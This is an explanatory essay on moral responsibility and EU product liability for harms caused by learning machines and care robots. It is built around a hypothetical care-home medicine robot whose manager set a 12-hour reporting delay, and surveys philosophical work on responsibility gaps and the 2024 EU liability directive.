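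Sometimes nobody is clearly to blame, yet somebody still needs to do these things. Nyholm and Lang, writing about health-care AI whose workings nobody can inspect, argue that in such cases the people involved should voluntarily take some responsibility for things they are not strictly blameworthy for, though lawyers might advise them against it.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the way people usually assign responsibility for what a machine does, which is to hold responsible whoever had control over it. If the machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results, because she knew what to expect and chose to use it. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer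 is to blame.

Matthias argues that machines that learn while in use break the connection between control and responsibility. He imagines an advanced version of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, then runs into a small child in a flat and injures him. The parents could not have predicted this, and the manufacturer could not have known what the dog would learn in that flat. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its maker can't remove them all beforehand. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to be responsible. Society must either accept this gap in responsibility or give up learning machines, and he considers the second option unrealistic.

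The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007 but came to a stricter conclusion. Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers can say they warned the army that the weapon might choose wrongly, and the commander can say he didn't choose the target. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and he concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

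The robot with the 12-hour delay doesn't create a gap of this kind. It learned nothing, and anyone who had read its settings could have predicted exactly when it would send its message. But suppose the robot had lengthened the delay itself, after learning that nurses marked early messages as unhelpful. Then the 12-hour delay would not have been the manager's choice, and the designer would not have foreseen it.

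Even then, the designer would have a weaker excuse than Matthias suggests. An engineer who rewards a robot for avoiding complaints can expect it to send fewer messages, even if she can't predict which ones, and she could have capped the delay. People are often responsible for taking a foreseeable kind of risk even when they could not foresee the particular accident. Matthias accepts a little of this, allowing that a company might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers, though not for what a particular lift then does.

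### Three replies

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that no one will be to blame for some harms done by learning machines, but deny that this is new or always wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) summarise their argument in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. It can accept such failures from AI too if designers keep the risk as low as is technically feasible, both overall and for each person.

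Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes people can set standards of reasonable care for AI, as engineers have for bridges, which lawyers and philosophers still dispute. The home's manager could fairly say that he had no standard for how soon a robot must report a missed heart tablet, but he would still need a reason for not asking the prescriber.

Deborah Johnson, who used the example of the landmine, gave a different reply in a 2006 article. She argues that computer systems are not moral agents but are not neutral either, because people have designed purposes into them. When a system acts, the designer's intentions, the system's built-in tendencies and the user's intentions all contribute, so people should evaluate designer, artefact and user together. (Her "user" is whoever puts the system to work, here mainly the manager.)

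In the case of the delay, this means examining the settings screen, which made a careless choice easy by offering 24 hours as readily as one, whatever its designer intended. The manager's carelessness then made that flaw dangerous. Judging only the screen or only the manager would miss part of what went wrong. But Johnson's approach doesn't provide a way to divide the blame after examining all three, and this gets harder as more companies contribute parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* credits Johnson and Thomas Powers with the point that responsibility is harder to assign in more complex systems.

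Santoni de Sio and Mecacci themselves reply that there are at least four gaps, with different causes:

- **Culpability.** Something goes wrong that people could have avoided, but each of them has a legitimate excuse.
- **Moral accountability.** People can't explain their own actions to one another. For example, a doctor may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from an AI system.
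- **Public accountability.** Citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private company wrote its software and won't disclose how it works.
- **Active responsibility.** People who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Matthias worried about only the first of these gaps, and the 12-hour delay hardly creates it, because the manager has no good excuse. The delay does create a gap in moral accountability, since the nurse can't tell the family why nobody came. If a town council runs the home and the supplier refuses to explain the settings, there is also a gap in public accountability. The most serious gap is in active responsibility. It began months before the collapse, when the manager treated a medical decision as a way to reduce interruptions.

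### Whether a limit closes the gap

Matthias's argument excuses people because they can't predict what a learning robot will do. A fixed limit makes a robot more predictable, which removes much of that excuse. Most of the responsibility then moves to whoever wrote the limit. The family can ask the manager why he chose such a long delay, but they might never have found out the reason if a learning robot had chosen it.

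A limit can also cause harm by preventing help. Suppose the robot passes the resident's open door at 15:00 and detects that she is short of breath. It drives on because its rules forbid it to mention her medicine after two reminders or to contact the nurse before 20:00. The nurses had handed over the medicine round because they expected the robot to tell them about problems, so the manager's rule blocked help they were relying on. The manager could argue that he only stopped the robot from doing something, and that failing to help is less serious than doing harm, but this would be more convincing if the home had never used a robot.

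However, the person who sets a limit isn't to blame for every harm that results from it. A resident may refuse her tablet when the robot first offers it and again after each of the two reminders it is allowed, then fall ill, although a third reminder would have persuaded her. But the limit also protects everyone else from nagging. If the home had good reasons for it and made an exception for emergencies, the limit may have been reasonable despite her illness. Whether the person who set it is to blame depends on what they could have found out at the time.

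The manager could have seen the problem with a rough calculation. Suppose residents refuse heart tablets 200 times a year, and one refusal in 500 leads to an emergency that a nurse could have prevented if the robot had told her within an hour. Waiting 12 hours to tell her would cause an average of one avoidable emergency every two and a half years. If every prompt report led to a ten-minute visit, prompt reporting would take about 33 hours of nurses' time a year. These figures are invented, but a manager with only a vague idea of the real ones should have suspected that the delay saved too little time to justify the risk.

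Responsibility can shift to whoever set a limit only if people can tell who that was. The designer offered delays of up to 24 hours because some drugs can be delayed that long, and the manager assumed that any value on the menu was safe. The prescriber never saw the setting, and the nurse trusted the robot. Scholars call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies can have this problem without using learning machines, though AI can make it worse. A home that records an owner and a reason for each limit will at least know whom to ask about the 12-hour delay.

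### Blaming the nearest person

When many people contribute to a harm, the person closest to it may get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. A human operator in this position takes the blame for harm done by an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it.

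The nurse is in this position. She was on duty when the resident collapsed, and the family will meet her before they meet the manager or anyone from the robot company. The home may also say, truthfully, that a nurse supervised the robot at all times. Tomašev and colleagues' account of delegation includes a transfer of authority as well as responsibility. The home made the nurse responsible for residents who missed their medicine, but gave her no authority over the delay and didn't tell her about it.

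In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people feel when software restricts their choices. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone that got into difficulty, for instance because of bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

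One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI system greyed out actions it labelled unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from. The system always left a correct action available, except in the last round, when every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI system and its developer were, using seven-point scales.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, and felt they knew less about the situation. The groups with two, four and six actions didn't differ significantly in how responsible they felt, so a choice between two actions was enough to preserve the feeling.

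Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly between the groups. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI system's responsibility didn't either, but the results section reports a difference between the group with one action and the group with six. If people with no choice felt less responsible but didn't hold the developer more responsible, they may have left some of the responsibility unassigned.

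Participants restricted to one action decided faster and more accurately than the rest, but those with two did no better than those with six. Faas and colleagues therefore question whether the law should require human oversight when the overseer has no meaningful choice. They also warn designers against adding pseudo-choices that can't help. Participants could always reject every action but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because that wouldn't have saved the drone.

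The experiment measured feelings of responsibility, and a person can feel innocent and still be to blame. The participants were novices, and no real drone crashed. Faas and colleagues didn't ask about the organisation that deployed the drone, which corresponds to the care home. Even so, the results suggest that if a home wants its nurses to take responsibility for refusals, it should tell them of each refusal early enough to act and give them at least two options that could help, such as visiting the resident at once or phoning the prescriber.

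### Whether the robot could be responsible

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that a robot might not be responsible even if it had every ability that moral agents need, because of how it got its abilities and values. Other critics usually name an ability that robots lack, such as consciousness, and roboticists reply that they can build it into the next generation. That reply doesn't answer Hakli and Mäkelä, because they already assume that engineers will succeed.

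In a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann works on philosophy for twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she values many other things more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to work like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works just as hard as Ann, and when she reflects on her new life, she approves of it. The two women are now psychologically alike, but Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, because someone else imposed Beth's values on her.

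On this view, a robot resembles Beth, because engineers gave it its basic goals and it can't get rid of them. Learning doesn't change this, because a robot needs some goal, such as a reward to maximise, before it can learn anything, and that goal then guides what it learns.

One objection is that people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters. They imagine a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, comes to regret the killing, and becomes a peace activist. A robot seems unable to give up its basic goals in this way. But they say the influence need not come from another agent. Evolution has given people some desires they can't get rid of, such as the desire to avoid pain, so Hakli and Mäkelä need to explain why these don't undermine human responsibility too. They offer their argument as support for a common intuition and don't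 claim to have settled the question.

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, reaches the opposite conclusion by looking at how people hold one another responsible. We can't observe other people's motives, so we mostly respond to their behaviour. Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house so he can watch a match. If his friend's resentment hurts, he may keep his next promise just to avoid more of it. Praise and blame therefore train people to follow moral rules, whatever their reasons. Gogoshin concludes that anyone who can reliably follow these rules is morally responsible, and that a robot would be too if engineers could build one that does so. A stricter standard would probably exclude many people.

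It would still be odd to blame a robot, since it can't feel guilt. Gogoshin replies that an agent can be responsible even if actively blaming it would never be appropriate, and proposes other ways to deal with what blame can't achieve. The position is coherent, but it leaves out much of what the resident's family would want from holding someone responsible.

The medicine robot probably fails Gogoshin's test of reliably behaving as morality requires. It reliably followed the home's rules, but those aren't the same as moral rules, and it drove past a woman who was struggling to breathe. Even a robot that passed couldn't pay damages with its own money or correct the delay in other homes, so the manager and the designer would still have their duties however the philosophical dispute was settled.

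In *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare*, a paper on nursing philosophy, Andtfolk and Estman (2026) hold that robots bear no responsibility for their actions and that responsibility remains with caregivers, designers and institutions. Listing caregivers first could mislead a care home into thinking they are the most responsible. Caregivers deal most directly with residents, but in the case of the delay, the caregiver had less control than the designer or the institution.

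Many people also want to punish the machine. In the main study of *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021), 3,315 Americans considered a harmful act in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either under supervision or fully autonomously. On a scale from 0 to 3, their wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. They thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done, rating their awareness 0.54 on average.

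On average, participants also doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or satisfy the desire for retribution, and they opposed letting machines own assets to pay damages. John Danaher calls this kind of conflict a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but find no suitable wrongdoer. He warns that they may then look for a scapegoat.

A care home could make a scapegoat of the robot or the nurse. If the home sends the robot back, some relatives may feel better, and nobody may ask who chose 12 hours. Participants in the study also held a human supervisor more responsible when the machine was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. The home could therefore draw blame to the nurse by calling her the robot's supervisor, even if she had no way to supervise it.

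### What European product liability law will require

A court can order compensation without settling who deserves blame. Under strict product liability, the person harmed must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updates these rules for software and AI. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while a directive from 1985 still covers older ones. A robot that a home bought in November 2026 therefore stays under the old rules. An update or the robot's own learning could bring it under the new rules, but only if the change is so substantial that the law treats the robot as a new product.

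The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must also have in place by 9 December. In June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its law, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that on 4 December Ireland still hadn't published a draft law, although the responsible department expected to meet the deadline. Britain has no such rules yet, but its Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on a proposal to treat software and AI as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

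Three changes matter most for robots:

- **Software.** Software is a product, even if it runs on a remote server, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. If a defective language model makes the robot defective, the resident can claim against the robot's maker and the model's supplier.
- **Updates.** A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive doesn't itself oblige companies to supply updates.
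- **Learning after sale.** Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

The rule on learning largely closes Matthias's gap for compensation. The maker of a robot dog could no longer avoid paying merely because the dog had taught itself to gallop. Some of the gap remains because a manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove this defence for some products.

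In the case of the delay, the resident would have to show that the robot lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. A designer can easily foresee that a busy home might lengthen the delay, and residents are often frail, so a court might find that the software should have rejected a 12-hour delay for a heart drug. A warning on the screen might not protect the designer from liability, because under the preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

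If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with the preamble's example of a smoke alarm, courts must also consider whether it failed to do so. If the company sold the robot's reports as protection against missed medicine, the resident could argue that reports delayed by 12 hours failed to provide that protection.

The manager's mistake would not reduce what the designer owed her, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction for the acts of third parties. Her own fault could reduce it, but a court might well decide that a competent refusal of treatment isn't a fault. She would normally have to prove the defect and that it caused her injury. If technical complexity made this excessively difficult, she would only have to show that both were likely. The court would also presume a defect if the company failed to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

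The care home is the party most responsible in this case, but it is mostly outside the new directive. It would count as a manufacturer only if it substantially modified the robot and then put it into service, and choosing a value from the designer's menu probably doesn't qualify. Her claim against the home would depend on national law, such as the rules on negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

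The directive is also one-sided in the harms it covers. A person can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and the loss of private property or data, but not for a breach of privacy alone. If the robot waits too long to report a refused heart tablet, the designer may have to pay. If it tells a resident's daughter about every vitamin pill the resident refuses, the resident has no claim under the directive, though she may have one under data protection law. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits may therefore make its robots report too much. Care homes that want to protect residents' refusals should write that protection into their contracts.

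A right to compensation also doesn't guarantee payment. If the manufacturer is bankrupt, member states may compensate the victim through a public or private scheme, but they don't have to. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "legal solutionism" for the belief that new liability rules can fix the whole problem. Even if the designer's insurer paid the resident, she would not learn from the payment why nobody came to her room.

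### Duties of the designer and the operator

The law requires only some of the duties below. The others are proposals based on the case of the delay.

| | Designer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robot starts work | Cap each delay at a safe value for the type of drug, and let signs of an emergency override every delay | Ask the prescriber about each delay, and record who chose it and why |
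| While it is in use | Supply safety updates, and contact homes that choose unusually long delays | Tell nurses and residents how long the robot waits, and let any nurse shorten the delay |
| Blame | Identify who approved the range of settings | Identify who chose the setting, and don't discipline a nurse for something she couldn't have known |
| Explanation | Hand over the records and explain in plain words what the software did | Have the manager, not the nurse, tell the resident and her family why the home chose the delay |
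| Compensation | Pay for harm from defects, including those that come from updates or learning, and carry insurance for this | Pay for harm from the home's own carelessness, and carry insurance for this |
| Putting things right | Correct the fault in every home that uses the robot | Shorten the delay the same day, and check every resident whose refusal the robot hasn't yet reported |
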